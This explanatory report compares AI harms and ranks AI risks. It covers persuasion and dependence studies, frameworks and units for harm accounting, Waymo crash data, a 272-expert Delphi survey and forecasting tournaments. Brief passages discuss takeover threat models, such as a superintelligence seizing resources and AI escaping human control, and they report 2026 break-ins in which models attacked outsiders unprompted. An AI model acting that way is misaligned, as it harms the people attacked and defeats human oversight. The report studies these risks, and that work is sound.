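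Conversations with chatbots may influence people more than fake images do. In an experiment with almost 77,000 people in Britain, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive on political questions also tended to make them less accurate. Participants had agreed to talk politics with a chatbot, so the effect on ordinary voters could be much smaller. AI can also weaken the sources it draws on. The Pew Research Center found that Google users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared, compared with 15% when none did. A newspaper that loses those readers may eventually employ fewer reporters, but nobody has traced the whole sequence from AI summaries to a less informed public.

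The evidence on dependence is strongest for particular skills. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied secondary-school pupils in Turkey who practised mathematics with GPT-4. These pupils solved 48% more practice problems correctly, but scored 17% worse than other pupils in an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this drop in exam scores. In Poland, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before their clinics adopted an AI detector and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes at the clinics could explain some of that fall, but if the detector caused it, a specialised system far from the frontier harmed patients whose colonoscopies were done without it. Neither study comes close to showing that whole societies will lose the ability to govern or think without AI.

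Economic concentration is easy to see in spending. Five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, largely in data centres, and the International Energy Agency expected a further 75% rise in 2026. Few rivals could match that, but spending doesn't guarantee a lasting monopoly. Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, but in September 2025 a US judge declined to break up the company, partly because chatbots had begun to compete with it.

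Political power is harder to measure. Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by AI investors and executives, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million, but the industry's groups did poorly in the 2026 midterms. A more worrying possibility is that governments and companies will no longer need to bargain with workers, officials or soldiers whom AI can replace. This is still conjecture, and US federal documents almost never set out measures against it.

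### How smaller harms could add up to a catastrophe

Everyday harms from AI may contribute to existential risk. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones. In a decisive catastrophe, a single abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the resources it needs for its goal, destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In an accumulative one, many smaller disruptions weaken society over years until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this with climate change, where each emission is minor but the combined effect may be irreversible.

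Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a hypothetical scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information can't cooperate to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

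| Step in the argument | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Separate AI systems cause local harm | Strong, as with the Dutch benefits model and false face matches |
| The harm spreads to other parts of society | Good within a single field, such as finance; weak between fields |
| Different harms make one another worse | Plausible, but nobody has measured it for AI |
| Society becomes less able to recover from shocks | None that isolates AI |
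| A shock causes an irreversible collapse | None |

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed by disrupting economies and supply chains everywhere. But most economies recovered from the pandemic, which suggests that connected societies can also be resilient. Kasirzadeh also argues that a modest shock could bring down a fragile society, but the shock in the invented scenario is so large that it might devastate a healthy one, so it's unclear how much the accumulated harms contribute.

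Critics can also object that the argument is hard to refute. Its supporters can count any bad trend as accumulation and a recovery as a temporary pause, and Kasirzadeh's diagram of the process allows for such recoveries. The diagram gives no dates, and the paper leaves the critical thresholds to later work. Kasirzadeh answers a similar complaint, that the process is too complex to predict, by calling for simulations and for monitoring that could detect early warning signs. That is a good reason to study the problem, but it doesn't establish what finding would count against the hypothesis. The decisive hypothesis has the same difficulty, because the absence of a superintelligence takeover so far is what its supporters would expect even if one is coming.

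Researchers could make the accumulative hypothesis testable by stating a prediction in advance. For example, they could predict that regions where AI has replaced more local news and office work will recover more slowly from a bank failure or a major storm than similar regions where it has replaced less. If both groups recovered equally fast across many such shocks, the hypothesis would look weaker.

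Kasirzadeh's proposals combine central oversight of the most advanced AI with a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025) argues that AI will reshape labour markets and public debate long before it endangers humanity. Much of the sector monitoring would be worth paying for even if no collapse came. For example, an air monitor in south Memphis or better records of which employers hire beginners would help people whom AI may already be harming.

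## How to enter unlike harms in one account

The harms described so far include deaths from air pollution, debts, months in jail, chatbot conversations that went badly, and rents that rose by $70 a month. To compare attention with harm, analysts have to record them all in the same way, even if they never calculate a single total.

### What to record

An account of AI harm needs nine pieces of information for each entry:

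1. The system: whether it is a general-purpose model or a specialised one, and whether it learns from data or follows fixed rules.
2. The mechanism, step by step from what the system did to the damage. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* argues that preventing harm depends on knowing how it happens in practice.
3. The people harmed, including whether they chose to use the system.
4. The number affected, as a range.
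5. The severity, for a typical person and for those worst affected.
6. The time span: which years the entry covers and how long the harm lasts.
7. The part caused by AI, meaning the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the system.
8. The quality of the evidence. The four tiers that Mengesha and colleagues use for incident trends work here too.
9. Any benefits to set against the harm. A framework for regulators from the American policy group SCSP lists examples of both side by side.

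The share of a harm caused by AI is the hardest part to estimate. Suppose an agency's model flags 1,000 families, who then wrongly lose their benefits, and officials would have picked 600 of them anyway. The model's share is 400 families, or 40%. If none of the 1,000 would have suffered without a harsh repayment rule, the rule's share is 100%. The shares add up to 140% because removing either cause would have spared the same 400 families. An analyst therefore shouldn't subtract AI's share from 100% and attribute the rest to other causes.

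### The CSET AI Harm Framework

Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, offer a test for which harms to include in the account. They wrote the paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, after a year of annotating about 100 entries in the AI Incident Database. Under this test, an AI harm has four elements: an entity, such as a person or a company; a harm that the entity suffered or could reasonably have suffered; an AI system; and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour.

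An AI system is directly linked to a harm if the harm would not have occurred had the system been absent or behaved differently. A driverless metro train hit a wall in Delhi in 2017 because staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check, so the crash was not an AI harm. The death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona the following year was an AI harm, because the car's model had difficulty recognising someone crossing outside a crosswalk. This yes-or-no test can determine whether to include an incident, but not how much AI contributed to it.

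The framework calls a harm that occurred an "event" and a harm that could reasonably have occurred an "issue", which is close to the distinction between harm and hazard. A car running a red light and hitting a pedestrian is an event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near miss, which the framework counts as a kind of issue. Events and issues belong in separate accounts because a future catastrophe has a probability rather than a number of victims.

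The framework also separates tangible harm, which an outsider can observe and verify, from intangible harm, such as discrimination or distress. CSET's annotators agreed most often about deaths and disagreed more about intangible harms. For example, an AI camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people might call that an inconvenience, while others might say it distressed the fans or the referee. Tangible harms aren't necessarily more serious than intangible ones. In CSET's version for the AI Incident Database, scraped skin is tangible and racial discrimination is intangible. An account that kept only tangible harms would be easier to check but would leave out much of what critics of the focus on frontier models care about.

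Hoffmann and Frase let users choose their own definition of AI, and they left severity and the number of people affected for later work.

### Deaths, healthy years, money, people and rights

Deaths are the easiest unit to agree on, but they leave out everyone who survives. Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) include survivors by adding the years that people lose through early death to the years they live in poor health, weighted by how bad the condition is:

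DALYs = years of life lost + (years with the condition × disability weight)

The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. If each of the 144 former Facebook moderators in Kenya diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder lived with it for five years at an assumed weight of 0.2, the total would be 144 × 5 × 0.2, or 144 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) lists a remaining life expectancy of 40.7 years for a 40-year-old American, so that total is equivalent to about three and a half deaths at that age. DALYs work for illness and injury, but there is no disability weight for losing a vote or a reputation.

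Money can measure more kinds of harm, because government economists also put a price on small risks of death. In an example from the EPA, the US environmental regulator, 100,000 people would each pay $100 on average to cut their chance of dying that year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, and this sum is called the value of a statistical life. It doesn't measure what anyone would pay to save a particular person.

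The value depends on choices that people dispute. Kearsley's range for 2026 is $6.6 million to $21.5 million, and the value of a single year of life rises from $611,000 to $1.03 million if the analyst discounts future years at 7% instead of 3%. In February 2026 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew draft guidance (Federal Register, 2026) that had proposed counting a child's life at twice the value of an adult's. The value also rises with income, so an analyst who adjusted it for local earnings would count a Kenyan's death as a much smaller loss than an American's.

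Measuring harms in money can also make very different ones look alike. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) mentions an AI-assisted scam that cost a company $25.6 million. At about $14 million per statistical life, that loss equals nearly two deaths, but few people would consider it as bad as two people dying.

Counting the people affected takes the least evidence but ignores severity. By that measure, Robodebt, which affected 433,000 people, was about 27,000 times as bad as the 16 known wrongful arrests after false facial recognition matches.

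None of these units fits rights violations. In court settlements, Randal Reid received $200,000 for nearly a week in jail, while Michigan's claimants averaged about $2,500 before legal fees. Those sums probably reflect what lawyers thought they could win more than how badly the state had treated each person. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* separates rights incidents from safety incidents, and an account of harm can do the same. It can leave the money cell empty and record which right the system or its user violated, how many people were affected, how long the violation lasted and whether they got a remedy.

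### When two catastrophes differ by a factor of 142

Severity scales are meant to avoid the need for a common unit by giving each harm a level. An early CSET scale, which the AI Incident Database still displays, put a few deaths at the same level as major disruption of civil liberties across a region. It also put near misses at the same level as actual harms.

Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, built a more detailed scale based on CSET's categories, with five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of ten types of harm. A language model uses the scale to rate incidents, and spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents may have a rating one or two points away from a human's. A one-point difference matters because each of the three middle levels covers a hundredfold range of financial loss.

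The version published by MIT FutureTech, a research group, puts more than a million deaths and a financial loss of $100 billion at the same top level. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million. At that value, $100 billion is equivalent to about 7,040 deaths, so the two thresholds differ by a factor of 142. Kearsley's low and high values would give factors of 66 and 215.

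The thresholds for the lower levels don't match either, though they are closer. The table takes "casualties" on the scale to mean deaths.

| Level begins at | Deaths | Financial loss | Loss expressed as deaths | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 | $1 million | 0.07 | 14 |
| Severe | 100 | $100 million | 7 | 14 |
| Catastrophic | 1 million | $100 billion | 7,040 | 142 |

Hurricane Katrina, which killed well over a thousand people in 2005 and did roughly $125 billion of damage, would count as catastrophic on this scale because of the damage. A disaster that killed 900,000 people and destroyed little property would count only as severe. The scale also has no level for a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion. California's SB 53 is far more consistent. Its thresholds are 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage, and $1 billion is equivalent to about 70 deaths.

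This arithmetic doesn't prove that the money threshold is too low, because very large financial losses can also kill people through poverty or failing hospitals, and a value of life drawn from tiny risks to individuals may not suit the death of a million people. But it would take a great many indirect deaths to close a gap this large.

Mylius states that the levels are not equivalent across categories, so the scale can compare one financial loss with another but not a financial loss with deaths. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* instructed its 272 experts to give each risk the highest level it reached on this scale in any category. Their probability of a "catastrophic" outcome is therefore not the probability of a million deaths, and may mostly reflect financial losses. The paper acknowledges that the levels might not match, and suggests that permanent authoritarian rule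 might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. Anyone who uses the scale should report which category produced each rating, and surveys should ask about deaths and money separately.

### Harm counted twice and harm left out

A Dutch family that lost its childcare benefits suffered a financial loss, possible discrimination and a breach of its rights. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, counts in its incident tracker overlap in this way, so adding up the categories could count one family three times. Giving each event a single entry that lists its types of harm avoids this.

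Double counting is harder to notice when the same harm appears in two units. Han and colleagues attributed 433 deaths and $6.7 billion in health costs to US data centres in 2023. At $14.2 million each, 433 deaths come to $6.1 billion, so most of the health costs are the same deaths expressed in dollars. Adding a second team's estimate for the same power plants would also count the same harm twice. Some events do need two entries because they cause separate losses. The two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max, which Hoffmann and Frase cite as an algorithmic harm, killed 346 people and destroyed two aircraft, and an account should include both losses.

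The opposite error is to treat missing data as no harm. The tracker's lowest level, negligible, includes incidents for which nobody reported the type of harm being rated. In an earlier version, only one incident scored above negligible for direct environmental damage. The tracker isn't built to capture diffuse harm, so this count doesn't show that AI barely harms the environment. The account should leave a cell blank when data is missing and report the number of blank cells with any total.

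Governments can make the same mistake. The EPA recently stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of its air pollution rules. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* replies that regulators have always worked with uncertain estimates. If a comparison includes the dollar cost of a filter but no dollar value for the lives it saves, it counts those lives as worth nothing.

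### Automated taxis and net harm

An account can also include the harm AI does but omit the harm it replaces. By June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel and had been in roughly 180 crashes that caused injuries. An incident database would show about 180 harms. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same places would have had about 1,020 such crashes, or about 840 more.

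Waymo has an obvious interest in that comparison, but other evidence supports it. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) analysed the first 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study in Traffic Injury Prevention. They found 79% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions.

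Kusano and colleagues work for Waymo. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made an independent comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in *Rise of the machines*, though they had to use Waymo's mileage figures. They read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. In about 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 14 injury crashes, or 0.28 per million miles, compared with 1.49 for human drivers. Waymo's latest rates are higher for both its cars and human drivers, at 0.67 and 3.77, partly because the company raises the human figure to allow for unreported crashes. The reduction is almost the same, at 81% in the Insurance Institute's comparison and 82% in Waymo's.

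Some of the reduction occurs because nearly half of the Waymo vehicles in Teoh and colleagues' sample had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Neither figure measures the effect on deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes, but at the human rate they would have expected only about one in 50 million miles. The results also exclude motorways and other companies' cars.

The answer also depends on what the taxi replaces. At the rates Teoh and colleagues report, a Waymo car could drive five miles for each human-driven mile it replaced without being in more injury crashes. But the ride might add harm if its passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home. An account should show both the 180 crashes and the 840 avoided, because they affect different people.

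### Five entries worked through

The table applies the procedure to five harms from earlier sections. Blank cells mean that there is no usable estimate.

| | Dutch childcare benefits | US arrests after false face matches | US chatbots and self-harm | US data-centre air pollution | US rent-setting software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Specialised risk model | Specialised face matching | Mostly general-purpose models | Anything the data centres run | Specialised pricing software |
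| Mechanism | High scores led to checks, and harsh rules turned errors into debts | Police trusted a wrong match | Replies encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it | Power plants burned fuel to supply the centres | Landlords followed prices drawn from shared data |
| Who is harmed | Parents, with higher scores for those without Dutch nationality | Suspects, most of them Black | Users in crisis | People downwind | Tenants |
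| Number affected | 24,000 to 44,000 parents | At least 16 people | 4 to 8 million conversations | 320 to 650 deaths | About 4.5 million homes |
| Severity | Often tens of thousands of euros | Up to six months in jail | | Early death | About $840 per home |
| Time span | Model in use from 2013 | Since 2019 | 2025 | 2023 | 2023 |
| Part caused by AI | | Necessary in every case, along with police errors | | Perhaps 15%, or 50 to 100 deaths | All of the estimated increase, if the software counts as AI |
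| Evidence | Official records, with the number in dispute | Court cases | Estimate that relies on OpenAI's own tests | Models of emissions and health | One economic model, which RealPage disputes |
| Benefits | | | About 8 million good replies, effect unknown | | Higher income for landlords |

The lower Dutch figure leaves out the 20,000 parents whose status as victims is in dispute. The 15% for data centres is Muller's provisional figure for AI's share of their electricity use in 2025, so the share in 2023 was probably smaller. Severity is blank for chatbots because nobody knows how many of the failed conversations did lasting damage.

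In the rent entry, most of the $3.8 billion that tenants overpaid went to landlords, whereas a death from air pollution is a loss that nobody else gains. An account of who suffers should include both in full. An account of society's total loss should still count the death in full, but only the part of the rent increase that nobody received, such as the cost to people who gave up a home they could otherwise have afforded.

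### Whether to add everything up

The best argument for a single total is that people make these trade-offs anyway. A foundation that funds work on chatbots instead of rents has implicitly decided how the two compare, and explicit weights would let others challenge that decision. Leaving a harm out because it is hard to price usually gives it a weight of zero. US agencies have priced risks of death for decades, and the results are often useful. The turbine filter's cost could be compared with the damage it prevents only because both were in dollars.

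But a total for these five entries would depend mostly on guesses. Rents contribute $3.8 billion and AI's part of the pollution deaths about $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion. If one in 100,000 of the 4 million failed conversations led to a death, chatbots would add about $0.6 billion, less than pollution. At one in 10,000, they would add $5.7 billion, more than rents. Nobody knows the rate, so we can't tell from the total which harm is larger.

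A total would also hide the wrongful arrests. If each of the 16 were valued at the $200,000 that Reid received, they would come to $3.2 million, less than 0.1% of the rent figure. The US Coast Guard reminds its economists that monetised costs and benefits shouldn't alone decide whether a regulation is justified, and that some statutes require or forbid certain rules regardless of those amounts.

The case against a grand total is stronger for now, because the harms in the blank cells could outweigh those in the filled ones. Totals within one unit are safer, such as deaths from all causes, reported with a range and a list of what is missing. When a decision requires comparing unlike harms, an analyst can calculate the weight that would make them equal and let readers judge whether it is too high. For example, for the 16 known arrests to matter as much as one year of higher rents, each arrest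 would have to count as about $240 million of harm.

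## How to rank AI risks

Even after choosing one unit, such as deaths, an analyst has to compare harm that is happening now with harm that may never happen. The standard method is to rank risks by expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the international standard for risk management, ISO 31000, advises organisations to rank risks this way and divide their effort in proportion to expected harm. For a catastrophe, however, nobody can measure the probability.

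### Expected harm

To calculate expected harm, an analyst lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the probability of each by its severity, and adds up the results:

expected harm = (probability<sub>1</sub> × severity<sub>1</sub>) + (probability<sub>2</sub> × severity<sub>2</sub>) + …

Suppose a system has a 90% chance of killing nobody over five years, a 9% chance of killing 1,000 people and a 1% chance of killing a million. The expected toll is 0 + 90 + 10,000, or 10,090 deaths. More than 99% of it comes from the least likely outcome.

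Suppose one system is certain to kill 1,000 people a year for five years, while another has a 0.05% chance of killing 10 million people in that time and will otherwise kill nobody. Both have an expected toll of 5,000 deaths. But if the true chance of the disaster is 0.5%, the second system's expected toll is ten times the first's, and if it is 0.005%, it is a tenth.

Experience can't easily show which figure is right. Even at 0.5% every five years, there is a 90% chance of getting through a century without the disaster, so a long quiet period would be weak evidence that the risk is low. The risk of extinction is even harder to estimate. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people has an expected toll of 8,000, more than the 5,000 certain deaths, but no forecaster can reliably tell one in a million from one in a billion.

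Reporting the break-even probability, at which the ranking changes, is therefore more useful. In the example with 10 million deaths, it is 0.05%. Readers can then ask whether the evidence puts the true probability clearly above or below that figure, which is easier than agreeing on the true probability.

### Where extra effort does the most good

The best place to spend more money depends on how tractable a risk is as well as how large it is. Tractability is how much of the harm a given effort would remove. If €10 million could either prevent a tenth of the 5,000 certain deaths or cut the probability of the disaster by a hundredth, it would save 500 lives if spent on the first and an expected 50 if spent on the second.

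Money spent on neglected risks often does more good because the easiest work is still undone. Suppose the first €10 million spent on a large risk prevents 100 deaths and the next €10 million prevents 20, while the first €10 million spent on a smaller risk prevents 60. Splitting €20 million equally between them prevents 160 deaths, while spending it all on the larger risk prevents 120, so someone who is certain which risk is largest may still have good reason to fund work on others.

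When a harm can't be undone, that is a reason to act on weaker evidence. A benefits agency can switch off a bad model and compensate the families it harmed, however slowly, but nobody can correct a mistake that ends in extinction. Rules can be hard to undo too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed to harm.

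### The Delphi study of 272 experts

The most detailed attempt to rank AI risks is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which Saeri, Graham and colleagues published in June 2026. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. The 272 experts, from 37 countries, first answered in September 2025 and could revise their answers in October and November. All three rounds were completed by 214 of them.

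Each expert rated only those of the MIT repository's 24 subdomains that they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was by September 2030. They did this once for business as usual, where governments and organisations add no further measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", where they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

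| Risk | Mean severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics, or an AI race | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
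| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

These are the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual. In that scenario, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None fell below 5%.

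The result does not fully support either side of the argument about frontier models. Dangerous capabilities and weapons rank highest for probability of catastrophe, as defenders of the frontier focus would expect. But the other three risks that stayed above 10% are slow social and environmental harms of the kind critics say people neglect. US federal documents almost never set out measures against two of them, environmental harm and the concentration of power.

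The order of the top five isn't very meaningful, because their mean scores differ by only 0.05 points. Mean severity is also a poor substitute for expected harm. A risk certain to cause "substantial" harm, such as 50 deaths, scores 3, the same as a risk with equal chances of negligible and catastrophic harm, whose expected toll could be 500,000 deaths or more. Ranking by the chance of catastrophe would change the list. AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones isn't in the top five by mean severity, but its chance of catastrophe fell by eight points to 9% with mitigations. This implies a chance of about 17% without them, well above the figure for false information.

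The two scenarios also give a rough idea of which risks the experts thought were easier to reduce. In percentage points, the chance of catastrophe fell most for risks that started high, which had further to fall. As a proportion of the starting figure, it fell by 58% for competitive dynamics, about 44% for dangerous capabilities and weapons, and 39% for centralisation of power. Saeri and colleagues didn't specify the mitigations or ask what they would cost, so experts may have imagined quite different policies. They acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer to address a moderate risk that is easy to fix over a severe one that isn't.

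In a separate question, all the experts could choose up to three risks that most concerned them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 27% chose them. Overreliance and unsafe use came 8th in concern but only 20th in severity. Salience may be one reason for the gap, and the scoring may be another. The severity scale has ten categories of harm, including property damage and privacy, but none for loneliness, dependence or lost skills. A teenager's dependence on a chatbot would add little to the score unless it led to injury or death. The respondents also differed, because only the 111 or so experts who said they knew about overreliance could rate its severity, while everyone answered the question about concern.

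### Who took part and what they called a catastrophe

The panel was not a random sample of experts. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people directly or through referrals, and 163 of them completed the survey. The rest of the panel came through professional networks or a public form where people could nominate themselves. People who worry about AI may be more likely to take part, and people who study a particular risk may overrate it. Of the experts whose region is known, 79% were in North America or Europe and only two were in Africa. Nine worked at frontier AI companies.

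*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists selection bias, framing effects and anchoring among the general weaknesses of expert surveys. The Delphi method reduces pressure to agree with prominent colleagues, but it may add to anchoring. In the second and third rounds, experts saw a chart of the panel's answers, and their own earlier answers were already filled in.

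The published probabilities are means, so a few very worried experts can raise them a great deal. If eight experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 2% and two put it at 95%, the mean is 20.6%, although eight of the ten think a catastrophe very unlikely. The 95% intervals show how much the mean might change with a different sample of similar experts. They don't correct for this skew or show how far the experts might be from the truth.

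The definition of catastrophe is also loose, since either a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion qualifies. For example, at Muller's estimate of $24.6 billion a year, US data centres of all kinds would do $123 billion of environmental damage in five years. An expert who added up the years could call that a catastrophe. AI's share, at $3.7 billion a year, would come to only $18.5 billion. Only 34 experts claimed knowledge of environmental harm, the fewest for any risk, and how they calculated the damage could have changed the result.

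Taken literally, the panel's figures imply at least a 21.5% chance of some AI catastrophe by September 2030. If the 24 risks were independent, the chance of at least one would be more than 90%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this second calculation because catastrophes are probably correlated and they didn't ask about the combined chance. A 21.5% chance would be extraordinary if it referred to a million deaths, but it is much easier to believe if many experts were thinking of financial losses.

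### Lower figures from forecasting tournaments

Forecasters gave much lower probabilities in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about world events. They could win prizes for accurate forecasts and for persuasive arguments. The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity, about 800 million people, within five years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, probably nothing in recorded history would clearly qualify.

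| Median chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Domain experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2030 at 0.50%, 50 times their estimate for an AI catastrophe. By 2100, they thought a nuclear catastrophe was less than twice as likely as an AI one. The median estimate for a catastrophe of any kind by 2100 was 9% among superforecasters and 20% among experts, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

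The Delphi panel's estimate of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the tournament experts' 0.35%. Part of that gap comes from the threshold, part from using means instead of medians, and part from three years of progress in AI. Saeri and colleagues note that their results agree with estimates from forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but that standard is loose enough to count 2% and 20% as agreeing.

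A less likely disaster can still have a higher expected death toll. A 0.35% chance of 800 million deaths comes to 2.8 million expected deaths, while a 21.5% chance of exactly one million comes to 215,000. Even the superforecasters' 0.01% implies at least 80,000. A disaster that kills 800 million people has the same expected toll as 5,000 certain deaths if its probability is about 0.0006%, and both groups' estimates were well above that.

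If risks are ranked by expected deaths, the tournament's low percentages, which people sometimes cite as a reason not to worry, support giving catastrophic risk a high priority. A better objection to that ranking is that the percentages are too imprecise for this calculation. Someone who types 0.01% may mean only "almost certainly not", but multiplying that figure by the number of people who would die in the catastrophe gives 80,000 expected deaths.

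The tournament's track record doesn't settle which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall on the 38 shorter-term questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so. Both had made their forecasts before the release of ChatGPT. Underestimating AI progress is a reason to give the superforecasters' 0.01% less credence, but underestimating scores on a mathematics test doesn't necessarily mean they also underestimated the chance that AI kills 800 million people.

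The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a follow-up in April and May 2023 that brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, including nine superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. The aim was to find out through discussion why they disagreed, and the two sides were still far apart at the end.

### How official bodies set priorities

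Official bodies often set priorities when they choose what a document will cover, before anyone estimates how likely each risk is. The *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, is the clearest example. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations. The first edition, in 2025, also covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues dropped these subjects in 2026 to concentrate on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

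The report says that the evidence dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is thinnest, and that its narrower scope will complement other work, including that of a new United Nations scientific panel on AI. This division of labour is sensible if the other bodies cover the remaining risks. The narrower scope is also good evidence for critics who say that official attention has moved towards frontier models, though the report still covers fraud, unreliable systems, lost jobs and dependence on AI companions. It doesn't rank the risks or recommend policies.

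The report defines general-purpose AI unusually broadly. It includes models that predict the structure of many kinds of biological molecule, because people can adapt them to many tasks. The report therefore covers some of the biological tools that compute thresholds miss, but not face recognition or benefit scoring. It uses evidence only up to December 2025, before the summer's break-ins. On that evidence, it concludes that current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control and leave people no clear way to regain it.

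National risk registers do assign scores. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how officials place 95 risks and linked scenarios on a grid of likelihood and impact:

1. They describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event once they have excluded highly unlikely extremes.
2. They estimate its likelihood in one of five bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards, and two years for malicious acts, because those threats change faster.
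3. They score its impact from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions, including human welfare, the economy and essential services. The most severe consequences determine the overall score.
4. Experts from industry, local government, charities and universities challenge the results.

A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen scores 5 for impact, with a likelihood of 5% to 25%. Artificial intelligence is not listed as a separate risk on the grid. The government treats it as a chronic risk, a long-term problem like climate change, and expects officials to consider how it affects acute risks such as cyberattacks. In 2023 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience objected that AI was missing from the register's acute risks.

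The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers AI and 25 other long-term risks. It does not score them, on the grounds that probabilistic assessment is less effective for systemic, lasting problems. Readers therefore can't tell from it whether AI deserves more effort than, say, antimicrobial resistance. Its entry on AI focuses on frontier models but notes that many of the risks apply to other systems, and it mentions bias, jobs and energy use. A separate government register of AI risks includes loss of control, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jarvis, 2026).

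The grid would be a poor tool for the debate about frontier models even if it included AI. Officials exclude highly unlikely extremes, which leaves out many of the scenarios that contribute most to expected harm. Every catastrophe also gets the same impact score, whether it kills thousands of people or most of the population. Comparing risks assessed over two years with risks assessed over five can also mislead. A cyberattack with a 3% chance over two years falls in the 1% to 5% band, but at the same rate its chance over five years would be 7.3%, enough for the band above. The register would also leave out harms to individuals, such as a wrongful arrest or a wrongly stopped benefit, because it covers national emergencies.

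### Frontier models first

People who would put frontier models first can argue that the possible harm is large and that extinction is permanent. They can also argue that only a few companies build the most capable models, so a safeguard in one model can protect everyone who uses it or any product built on it. The Delphi panel partly agreed. For nearly every risk, it gave developers of general-purpose models and the bodies that govern AI the most responsibility for acting, and it considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable.

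The break-ins of 2026 support this position because they show that models can attack outsiders nobody asked them to attack. In August, OpenAI also said it couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached the critical level for cyberattacks. Neither event establishes how likely a catastrophe is, but both make it harder to argue that the danger depends entirely on abilities no model has.

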